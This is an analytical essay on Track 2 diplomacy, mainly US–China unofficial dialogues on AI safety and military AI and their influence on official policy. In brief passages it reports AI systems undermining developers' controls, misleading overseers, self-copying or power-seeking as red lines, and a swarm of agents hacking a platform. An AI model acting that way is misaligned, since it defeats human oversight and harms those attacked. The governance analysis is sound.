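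Water was probably an easier subject than Jerusalem. Experts had long argued for joint management of the shared aquifer, and the interim agreement of September 1995 set up an Israeli–Palestinian water committee and joint enforcement teams. *Joint aquifer management* reports that critics called these arrangements insufficient after early experience with them. On Jerusalem, one Israeli organisation passed information and ideas to the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of July 2000. The mediators tried some of these ideas in the negotiations, according to Çuhadar and Dayton, but the summit failed.

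Çuhadar also found that more people and ideas moved into official negotiations from one side than from the other, and that this imbalance was a barrier. An article from the Institute for Palestine Studies gives a Palestinian view of this problem in the Jerusalem talks. According to the article, Israeli think tanks coordinated and shared what they learned despite their political differences, while the Palestinians had no such strategy and the Israelis exploited divisions among them. It also argues that Israel's official position on Jerusalem nevertheless moved closer to the Palestinian one, and credits this more to the leadership of Orient House, the PLO's headquarters in the city, than to any dialogue.

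### Fifteen years of US–China nuclear talks

From 2004 to 2019, American and Chinese specialists met regularly to discuss nuclear weapons, usually in Beijing and Hawaii. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) reviews the series. Santoro took part as a co-organiser and Gromoll while a State Department official. The Pentagon agency that paid for nearly all of the meetings also sponsored the review. The Americans achieved their aim of learning what China wanted and feared, but not their aim of preparing the way for official talks.

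By the usual standards, the participants were well chosen to pass ideas to officials. The Chinese partners were two think tanks, one affiliated with the army and one with the Foreign Ministry. Serving officials and officers from both countries attended in a private capacity. Officers of China's nuclear missile force did not attend at first, later sat silently along the back wall, and eventually sat at the table and presented papers.

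Chinese delegates began by reading prepared statements, and Santoro and Gromoll estimate that the group needed three to five years to build enough trust to go beyond them. Agreeing on the meaning of basic terms took four to five years. Chinese delegates associated "deterrence" with blackmail, and "strategic stability" sounded to them like an American plan to stop China's rise. By the late 2000s, they were openly disagreeing with one another in front of the Americans.

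None of this produced official talks. Presidents Bush and Hu agreed in 2006 to start a nuclear dialogue, but their governments never started one. In 2010 Washington offered a detailed briefing on its new nuclear policy only through official channels, and Beijing declined it. After Presidents Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would recommend moving to official talks, and the organisers were ready to draft an agenda. Beijing still refused because, one Chinese participant explained, the government "was not listening to us".

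Several US administrations tried to engage Beijing on nuclear issues, mostly without success, McKeon and Melamed report in *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. China's leaders had reasons for reluctance that better dialogue could not remove. They expected the Americans to press them for details of their forces, and they saw secrecy as protection for an arsenal much smaller than America's. They also did not want nuclear weapons to be as central to their relationship with Washington as they had been to Moscow's.

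After repeated American requests for official talks, the Chinese side began to argue that these were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. A good Track 1.5 dialogue could therefore give a reluctant government an excuse to avoid Track 1. Here it was probably only an excuse, because Beijing had resisted official talks before it made the argument. The Americans suspended the dialogue after China failed to host meetings in 2018 and 2019, but in July 2020 Beijing again rejected arms control negotiations, this time three-way talks with Russia.

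American policy did not follow private views either. Chinese delegates wanted Washington to accept "mutual vulnerability", meaning that neither country could escape the other's retaliation. Senior Americans readily agreed in the meetings that this was already a fact, but said no president could say so to Congress, the public or allies such as Japan.

Santoro and Gromoll still judge the dialogue worthwhile for both countries. China publishes very little about its nuclear forces, so American participants valued even partial glimpses of its internal debates. The meetings gave early warning of Chinese anger over missile defences in Japan and South Korea. They also created a group of specialists who knew one another, and some Chinese participants became more open to compliance checks under a narrow agreement. These gains are plausible, but the evidence for them comes only from participants.

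Even an accurate account of the other side's position can mislead if only part of it is passed on. Chinese delegates assured the Americans that Beijing would not seek nuclear parity, but also said that it might need a larger and more varied force. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile to be in the low 200s in 2020 and more than 600 warheads in 2024. That is still far from parity, so the delegates may have been sincere and accurate, but an American who reported only the reassurance would have been badly surprised by the growth.

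Santoro, in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022), concluded that unofficial talks should never replace official ones and should work steadily towards starting them. American and Chinese officials held arms control talks in Washington in November 2023, four years after the unofficial dialogue stopped. Beijing suspended the official talks the following July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

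## The unofficial US–China talks on AI

The unofficial US–China dialogue on nuclear weapons ended in 2019. That October, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began a similar dialogue on AI and national security. Other groups have since started their own. Together, these dialogues have produced glossaries, lists of things that AI systems should never do, and draft standards for investigating accidents. They have also involved a lot of private conversation, which only the participants can judge.

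### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and CISS had held 14 rounds of their dialogue by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays by the Tsinghua team (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The ninth round took place in February 2024 and the twelfth a year later, both in Munich. The pace has slowed from three rounds in those twelve months to two in the next sixteen. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the dialogue meets in neutral countries and has received funding from the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity.

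Nobody at these meetings speaks for a government, but several of the Americans used to. Colin Kahl, who introduced a public session in January 2025, was under secretary of defence for policy under President Biden, according to the Brookings (2025) transcript. Ryan Hass helped to run Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in 2015. *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025) names Chris Meserole as a founding member. He left Brookings in 2023 to run the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' safety body.

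The Chinese delegation appears closer to its government. CISS's interim report on the dialogue (2024) names 17 people, including two retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University. Another person on the list is from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that Western analysts generally link to the Ministry of State Security. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

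The participants spent much of the first five years on vocabulary. By February 2023 the Chinese had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and the two sides had agreed on a joint interpretation of 25. A year later, in Munich, they discussed the first six, among them "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems". The public glossary came out in August 2024 and the institutes updated it in January 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by the recent graduate Yaqi Li. The glossary sets the American and Chinese definitions side by side without trying to merge them.

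The nuclear specialists had also needed four to five years to agree on basic terms, so their experience does not seem to have saved the AI group any time. The participants then started on the vocabulary of AI risk. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that they proposed 20 terms at the twelfth round and that each side defined nine.

A second working group planned to simulate typical military uses of AI, find the points where they could go wrong, and draft rules for AI weapons and procedures for a crisis. Sisson and members of the Chinese delegation wrote about the same subject in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. This work could save time for officials who later negotiate. But the dialogue's best-known product is a glossary, which a government can't accept or refuse as it could a testing rule, so it is weak evidence of whether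 the dialogue has changed anyone's position.

### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) focus on the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, convened the first session in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the series. It takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The forum began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced its independence.

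IDAIS publishes a statement after each session. The Chinese signatories have included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who founded CISS, and Xue Lan, who has chaired a committee of experts advising the government on AI governance. The chief executives of Zhipu AI and RealAI and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement in March 2024. The Western signatories have mostly been academics, although Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice statement.

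The requests became more specific over time. At Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, the scientists called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. In Beijing, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed five limits:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- None should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
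- None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

They also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to let AI products into global markets only if an international audit found that the producer's home regulations met a common standard. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. They said both developers and government funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

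The next statement, from Venice in September 2024, proposed institutions to back up these limits. States would agree on how to respond to an AI emergency, and developers would have to satisfy their national authorities that a system would stay within the red lines. The text, which appeared in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, also called for incident reporting and an international body that could eventually set verification standards.

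In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines". They added "verifiable" to address a weakness of the Beijing list, which used terms that are hard for an inspector to measure, such as "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently". They also wanted developers to evaluate and monitor advanced models before and after release, and to design systems to be safe from the start. By then, they argued that some existing systems had already shown a tendency to undermine their developers' controls.

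At the end of both the Beijing and Shanghai sessions, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company executives. The organisers wrote that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines, though this may have been politeness as much as policy. The organisers' accounts describe no comparable meeting with American officials. In Venice, the scientists presented their statement to a group of policymakers, but the organisers name only one of them, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

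The Shanghai session is the latest with a published date. Li also lists an undated session in London. In 2026 the Safe AI Forum's researchers attended events organised by others, including a workshop at Fudan University in March on how each country regulates the most advanced models. In May they joined a scientific exchange in Singapore, along with participants from Huawei and several Chinese universities. Singapore's government organised the exchange and wanted more investment in safety research, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026).

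### Generals, business people and visitors

Another series covers military AI in more practical detail. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes it using accounts from two American participants, one anonymous and the other Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. When Shanahan joined, around 2020, the group was working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons.

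The anonymous participant, a former senior official, said that the Chinese preferred to start with broad principles. To show why these were not enough, the Americans proposed exercises involving imaginary countries. In one, a faulty algorithm causes a weapon to hit an aircraft and kill its pilot. The participants quickly saw that the victim's government would not believe it was an accident unless the other side could show a record of testing. The group therefore drafted guidelines for testing, and standards for investigating an accident and keeping the weapon out of service until engineers had fixed it. The Americans intended to finalise the standards in Thailand in May 2024 and then turn to AI and chemical and biological weapons.

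This series has unusually direct links to officials on the American side. The American participants met Pentagon policy and technology staff before the trip and had another meeting arranged for afterwards. The former official described briefing old colleagues "over a beer". He hoped the Chinese participants did the same, but did not know whether they did.

The National Committee on U.S.–China Relations, a New York non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund run a dialogue on the digital economy for former officials, scholars and people from industry. Its subjects include AI, semiconductors and mobile networks. Discussions are off the record, but the participants publish recommendations. The eighth meeting took place in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, according to the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on the third day of the meeting.

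Some contacts are single visits. In April 2026, by their own account (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026, in *Ahead of Beijing*), three American specialists spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing arguing that loss of control over AI deserves joint attention. Steven Kelly, a former FBI agent who had served on the National Security Council staff, presented a method borrowed from intelligence work for spotting warning signs of loss of control. The three planned to continue the discussions at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July.

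### The proposals in order

| Date | Forum | What participants proposed |
|---|---|---|
| About 2020 | Shanahan's series | A voluntary code of conduct for the military use of autonomous weapons |
| By February 2023 | Brookings–Tsinghua | A bilingual glossary of AI terms in national security |
| 31 October 2023 | IDAIS, Ditchley Park | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Five red lines, registration of powerful models, audits as a condition of market access, a third of research budgets for safety |
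| April 2024 | Brookings–Tsinghua | Rules for AI weapons, and crisis procedures, based on simulated scenarios |
| May 2024 | Shanahan's series | Guidelines for testing military AI and standards for investigating accidents |
| September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | Emergency agreements, safety assurance to national authorities, incident reporting, research on verification |
| July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Mandatory safety evaluation, verifiable red lines with an international body, systems designed to be safe |
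| October 2025 | Digital economy dialogue | More communication between the two governments on digital issues |
| May to June 2026 | Tsinghua participants, writing in their own names | Channels for reporting major AI incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, human control of strategic weapons beyond nuclear ones |

Governments had already adopted or endorsed several of these ideas. On 30 October 2023, the day before the scientists met at Ditchley Park, Biden signed an order requiring developers of very large models to report to the government. China had already begun making public chatbots register with regulators, and its Global AI Governance Initiative of that month called for AI to stay under human control. The Pentagon had required thorough testing of autonomous weapons since 2012. A later official text that repeats one of these ideas is therefore weak evidence of a dialogue's influence.

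If a government adopted one of the more distinctive proposals in similar words, that would be much clearer evidence of influence. These proposals include the ban on unapproved self-copying, the link between audits and market access, the shared rules for investigating a weapons accident, and the exact figure of one third.

### Ideas that governments can disown

On the Brookings podcast in July 2026, R. David Edelman drew on his own time in office to answer people who doubt the value of Track 2. He said officials do not have time for "100-hour dialogues" and "50-page studies", so they rely on outsiders, whose work they can disown. He compared this to a UN expert group on cybersecurity in which he took part. He hoped that such talks contribute better ideas, but did not claim that they give better access than official ones. Hass added that the dialogue's progress over seven years has been "very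 jagged", with sudden gains after some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing.

That is a modest and reasonable case for holding the meetings, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because an organiser can call any unproductive meeting a pause before the next gain.

IDAIS relies more on publicity. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group in Washington, explains why publicity might help. Developers or officials may neglect safety measures because they expect the other country to neglect them too. If experts from both countries publicly say they are worried, each side has some reason to think the other might match its safety measures. Heide went on to co-found the Safe AI Forum, and the guide appeared on the day of the first IDAIS session.

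Its authors drew their advice from research on Track 2 diplomacy and from older meetings such as the Pugwash conferences. They recommended:

- funding that neither side would see as partisan
- a neutral location such as Singapore or Switzerland
- third countries at the table, so that the event looks less like a contest between two powers
- confidentiality about who said what, and perhaps about who attended
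- working groups to break a deadlock.

Organisers have followed only part of this. Brookings and CISS meet on neutral ground and let some members stay anonymous. IDAIS invites people from many countries and names its signatories, but two of its four dated sessions took place in China. Giving up neutral ground may have gained it meetings with Chinese officials.

### How the talks could do harm

Guest and his co-authors warned that a dialogue could make AI more dangerous. Arguing that AI might cause a catastrophe implies that it will be very powerful, and some listeners respond by wanting their own country to develop it first. Guest's group had seen this repeatedly in conversation, though they offered only anecdotes. They suggested keeping military uses off the agenda, because people tend to think about national security in terms of winners and losers.

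Two of the main series of talks do the opposite. I think the warning fits meetings of scientists better than meetings of retired officers, who don't need a dialogue to learn that AI matters in war. The pilot exercise also concerned an accident that neither side would want.

Participants might also give away technical know-how. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. It makes a model easier to control, but also more useful to its owner, which could be an army. The earlier guide described the extra risk from dialogues as small, because researchers can already publish papers and speak at conferences, and can still keep secrets in a dialogue.

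A participant could instead disclose how advanced his country's systems are to build trust, or reveal it by mentioning where a laboratory is investing. A rival could use this information to find a weakness, or become bolder knowing what it faced. It is less clear whether disclosure would also speed up the race. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which more disclosure makes the race more dangerous, and a later one in which it does so only if the race is "decisive", meaning that a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning.

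A simple formula shows what decisiveness means:

chance that A wins = a^d / (a^d + b^d)

Here a and b are the two sides' capabilities and d is the decisiveness of the race. If A is 10 per cent ahead, it wins with probability 0.52 when d is 1 and 0.72 when d is 10. When d is 10, each side has much more to gain from a small step forward, so it has more reason to skimp on safety if it learns that the other is close.

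Guest and Williams did not conclude that the talks should stop, but listed subjects that carry little of either risk, including red lines, lessons from regulation, outside audits of models, and tests for whether a model could evade human oversight. The list includes technical safety methods only if they do little to make models more capable. The IDAIS statements stay largely within that list.

Attending the talks could also damage a participant's reputation at home. Officials may think that private citizens are conducting foreign policy without permission, and others may see them as helping an adversary. Guest and his co-authors noted that this had happened to people associated with Pugwash, and sometimes to the conferences themselves. Safety advocates whose reputations suffered this way would lose influence over AI development. The guide recommends inviting people with varied views of the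 other country, including hawks, so that critics can't dismiss the group as pro-Beijing.

Spying is the most obvious risk, but the former official in Shanahan's series was relaxed about it. He assumed somebody at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans. The Americans wanted Beijing to hear their arguments, and he thought an intelligence report might be the fastest way to deliver them.

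### The already convinced

Critics suspect that these meetings mostly attract people who already agree. The IDAIS signatory lists partly support this. Of the 33 people listed as signing in Venice, 19 had signed at least one of the two earlier statements, and 11 had signed both. Xiao Qian of CISS observes that experts on both sides share similar concerns about AI whatever their political differences. She means this as encouragement, but a sceptic could attribute the shared concerns to who gets invited. Guest and his co-authors had advised organisers to choose people who were keen to work with others on safety.

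In China Focus, Li makes a related criticism of the American side. Li says the researchers who attend Track 2 dialogues and the analysts who brief congressional committees "operate in largely separate professional worlds". Private foundations that care about AI safety pay for the dialogues, while government contracts and donors close to the defence industry pay for much of the research that Congress hears. For example, Li says there is no procedure for passing the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that writes technical standards. The claim of separate worlds is plausible, but Li gives no attendance figures to support it.

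Some participants' careers contradict the idea that the talks are separate from government. Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon, and Shanahan's group briefed Pentagon staff around its meetings. Mark Beall, who travelled to China with Kelly in April 2026, has testified before Congress on AI and national security. The talks seem more separate from Congress than from the executive branch, and this may change with elections. Hass worked in Obama's White House and Kahl in Biden's Pentagon, so both probably have fewer former colleagues in government under Trump.

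People who agree about the danger can still disagree about a lot. Shanahan's group found that the two sides meant different things by an autonomous weapon and had misunderstood each other, although everyone present wanted to prevent accidents. Not all of them were persuaded of the case for safety, either. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 per cent. The Americans asked whether he really accepted a 25 per cent risk of an accident, and he asked what the harm would be: "One dead American?" The former official who told the story thought the Chinese official might have been joking.

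Chinese experts are closer to their government than Western experts are to theirs. Li notes that a Chinese safety research network launched in February 2025 includes two agencies with direct government ties, so Western colleagues cannot easily tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving his own analysis or the state's. The newsletter AI Safety in China collected Chinese experts' commentary around Trump's visit in May 2026 and said that such commentary helps to shape domestic debate but does not represent official policy. Guest and his co-authors pointed out that Soviet scientists at Pugwash were likewise closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs.

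Li proposes to connect the two American circles by appointing people to liaise between the dialogues and the standards bodies, recruiting participants into government, and having them brief Congress on what they learn about Chinese thinking. The briefings look easiest to arrange, because a member of Congress who distrusts China has as much reason as anyone to want the information. But Chinese participants who knew their remarks would reach a congressional committee would probably say less, a problem Li does not discuss.

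## What moved Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2026

If the unofficial talks work, the two governments' official positions should have moved afterwards in the direction the participants proposed. Between November 2023 and November 2026, Washington changed direction twice on AI safety, while Beijing's stated position moved much less.

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Signed the Bletchley Declaration and agreed to official talks on AI | Did the same |
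| May 2024 | Raised China's misuse of AI at the first official talks, in Geneva | Protested there against American technology restrictions |
| November 2024 | Affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Did the same |
| February 2025 | Refused to sign the Paris summit statement | Signed it |
| September 2025 | Rejected global governance of AI at the UN | Backed a larger UN role |
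| May 2026 | Described coming talks on AI "protocols" | Announced an intergovernmental AI dialogue |
| September 2026 | Agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents | Agreed to both, under the name AI |
| November 2026 | Described an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, and tightened chip curbs | Called for AI to stay under human control |

### Bletchley and Geneva

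The Bletchley Declaration acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it did not require anyone to act. On the second day of the summit the United States, Britain and eight other countries, but not China, agreed on a plan for governments to help test new models. Two weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials should discuss AI risk.

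Beijing's preferred phrase on AI safety, that AI must always remain under human control, predates the summits. Xi used it in Shanghai in July 2026, as CCTV News' *独家视频丨习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下* (2026) reported, but a Chinese government advisory committee had used the same words in a set of ethical norms in September 2021. Xue Lan, who chaired that committee, later signed statements from the scientists' dialogues, so the idea may have passed from Chinese policy into the unofficial talks. The remedies Xi listed in Shanghai, including technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, also repeated what he had told the Politburo in April 2025.

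The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the day Washington announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. They went badly. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) attributes this to the Americans bringing technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) gives much the same account. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* differs on one point, describing both teams as generalists without the authority or skill to deal with advanced models. In its view, this is why the channel did not survive the change of president.

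### The nuclear statement of November 2024

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 the Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached, so it is the best candidate for a success that began in unofficial talks.

Washington's position on human control of nuclear weapons did not change in Lima, and American officials had not needed outsiders to suggest it. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. In February 2023 the State Department put nearly the same language into a draft declaration on military AI for other states to join. In early May 2024 one of its arms control officials publicly asked China and Russia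 to match the commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made.

Beijing's position changed only a little. In September 2024, at a conference in Seoul, China declined to endorse a document on military AI that included the nuclear clause. The document contained much else, so the refusal does not prove that China objected to the clause. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted a narrower version that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American wording also covered the actions that inform that decision. These would include early warning and intelligence analysis, where an AI error could mislead a president who still gives the order himself.

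Few people close to the subject credit the statement to Track 2. MacCarthy and Schonander published their article at Brookings, which co-hosts the longest-running dialogue and would have reason to claim a success. They write that each government thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the official meeting in Geneva. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the prospects for AI talks, writes in the newsletter ChinaTalk that the governments themselves had a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. None of these writers tried to trace the statement's origin, so their silence about Track 2 is weaker evidence against its influence than a denial would be.

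The case for Track 2's influence rests on opportunity. Retired Chinese colonels took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, whose members were discussing rules for AI weapons that spring. A colonel who came to see the American request as harmless could have told former colleagues so, but nobody has published a briefing paper, minutes or a memoir showing that this happened. The published proposals are also weak evidence of influence, because the scientists' five red lines of March 2024 did not mention nuclear launch.

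The other explanations do better on some points and worse on others:

- **Bargaining over trade.** The Chinese delegation in Geneva wanted relief from chip controls. Xi agreed to the statement without getting any, and on 2 December 2024, sixteen days after Lima, Washington tightened the controls again. If the statement had a price, it was not chips.
- **Stronger models.** Models improved during 2024, but no publicly known accident that year brought AI near a nuclear launch, and the statement did not concern the models that were improving.
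- **Domestic politics.** Biden's party had lost the presidential election eleven days earlier, and Lima was his last meeting with Xi as president. A departing president wanted something to show for the relationship, and Xi could oblige him cheaply. This fits the date well, but it doesn't explain why Beijing found the sentence acceptable.

The commitment was probably acceptable to Beijing because it required nothing new. China has given no sign of wanting to hand nuclear decisions to a machine, and a government with a small arsenal and a promise never to use nuclear weapons first has less need for speed than one that plans to launch on warning.

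Suppose a researcher assigns a probability of 0.2 to the claim that Beijing would not have agreed in 2024 without the unofficial talks, then learns that American officials had held the idea for two years and were pressing it on Beijing directly. Suppose also that the probability of finding this evidence is 0.5 if the unofficial talks were necessary and 0.9 if they were not. The odds that they were necessary then fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.14, a probability of about 0.12. A Chinese document describing the unofficial channel could raise that probability a great deal, but Beijing rarely releases such documents.

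### Washington turns away, 2025

The American refusal in Paris came from the change of administration. Three weeks after revoking Biden's order on AI safety, the new administration sent Vice President JD Vance to tell the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". He was objecting more to international bodies than to joint action in general, since a day earlier President Trump had proposed an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using AI for verification.

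The shift came when the new government brought in its own officials, as one would expect if an election caused it. No trade bargain or AI accident is needed to explain it.

The shift in American policy counts against the hope that dialogue stabilises positions, because it happened while unofficial talks continued. The Brookings–Tsinghua group held its twelfth round in Munich in the same month as the Paris summit, and the scientists' series met in Shanghai that July. The participants who had served Democratic presidents had probably lost much of their access to the government.

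Beijing, which had signed in Paris, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. It had reasons other than safety to support international rules, since a broad body that included many developing countries would be friendlier to it than a group led by Washington.

### What brought the talks back

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that the company would not release the model to the public. Five weeks later Trump visited Beijing, and the two governments agreed to talk about AI again. MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point.

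American statements and policy also suggest that Mythos prompted the change. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", the danger that Mythos had made vivid. In June Trump signed an order that set up classified tests of advanced models' hacking abilities and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Developers' participation is voluntary, and the Asia Society describes the order as contested inside the administration. It is still a change in domestic policy, and its focus on hacking suggests the same cause.

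Mythos does not explain Beijing's willingness to talk as easily, because Chinese experts had asked for talks before it appeared. AI Safety in China records that Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for a return to official dialogue at Davos in January 2026, and that Fu Ying, the founder of the Tsinghua centre, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in Munich in February. Neither spoke for the government, but their requests fit what Beijing had been saying for years. Washington was the reluctant party in early 2026, and a commercial product release did more to change its position than a year of Track 2 meetings.

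After Mythos, both sides were alarmed. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the state, cited the model just before the summit as evidence that AI risk had become a global matter. Singer also describes a slower change in China, where the Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks and got results that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called similar to his company's. This may be partly due to contact between scientists, who share methods through papers as well as meetings.

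Personnel mattered too. David Sacks had given up his post running AI policy in the White House, and Trump had put Bessent in charge of the trade negotiations that led to the AI dialogue. But the administration had not fully accepted the case for AI safety. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the government's AI testing centre. In June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

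Bessent said in May that talks could begin within four to eight weeks. They began after about four months.

### The incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China held their first AI dialogue under Trump as part of the eighth round of trade talks, in New York. China's Commerce Ministry announced it alongside tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi approved a channel of this kind in Washington a few days later.

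The two announcements matched closely except for the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text kept "AI" throughout, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which compared the two. Neither government defined what counts as an incident. As Berkowitz pointed out, it was unclear what would be serious enough to report or what the report would have to contain.

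This is the agreement most like a Track 2 proposal. On 12 May Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua centre, had listed "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents" among the things the two governments could realistically do, and her colleagues made similar suggestions over the next month. The published proposals had come mostly from Chinese participants, but the American side proposed the idea in September. The idea was also obvious, since Washington and Moscow had opened a hotline in 1963. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) showed Chris Lehane of OpenAI describing discussions about an AI version of the "red telephone". If the probability of such a match is 0.9 when Track 2 was necessary and 0.6 when it was not, the same starting probability of 0.2 that Track 2 was necessary rises only to 0.27.

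Incidents were a more obvious source of pressure. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 19 September, the day before Bessent described his proposal, CNN reported that an American patrol had nearly boarded a merchant ship because a chatbot had helped an analyst misidentify its cargo. An officer checked the report in time. Bessent must have prepared his proposal before that story came out, so it cannot have been the cause, but the July attack came early enough that it could have influenced the proposal.

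Trade explains where the talks took place and perhaps when. Diplomats had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, but economic officials had since taken over the subject. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the next meeting would be and how senior the officials would be, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman referred the question elsewhere, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Leaders who meet four times in a year also need something to announce. But neither government appears to have given the other anything in return for agreeing to the AI channel. The extended trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, which will provide a better test. If the AI dialogue is part of a trade bargain, it should falter when the truce does.

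### Shenzhen

The governments had promised another round of the dialogue in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, described three likely subjects: a shared system for grading risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a place for other countries in the discussion. Its writers had spoken to a core participant in the Track 2 talks and to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. This shows that people in both groups talk to the same journalists, but not that one group briefs the other.

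It is unclear whether the November round of the US-China AI dialogue took place. On 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for November. Neither government has published a result from that round.

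The Shenzhen meeting instead produced a remark from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first part covers any military decision, including the choice of a single target, while the second covers only major operations, which nobody has defined. AsiaOne reported the remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

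The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), was written the day before and does not mention a military agreement. In it, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. In May, by contrast, Beijing had announced the AI dialogue as a formal outcome and Washington had published no matching statement. It is hard to hold a government to an agreement that only the other side has described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work.

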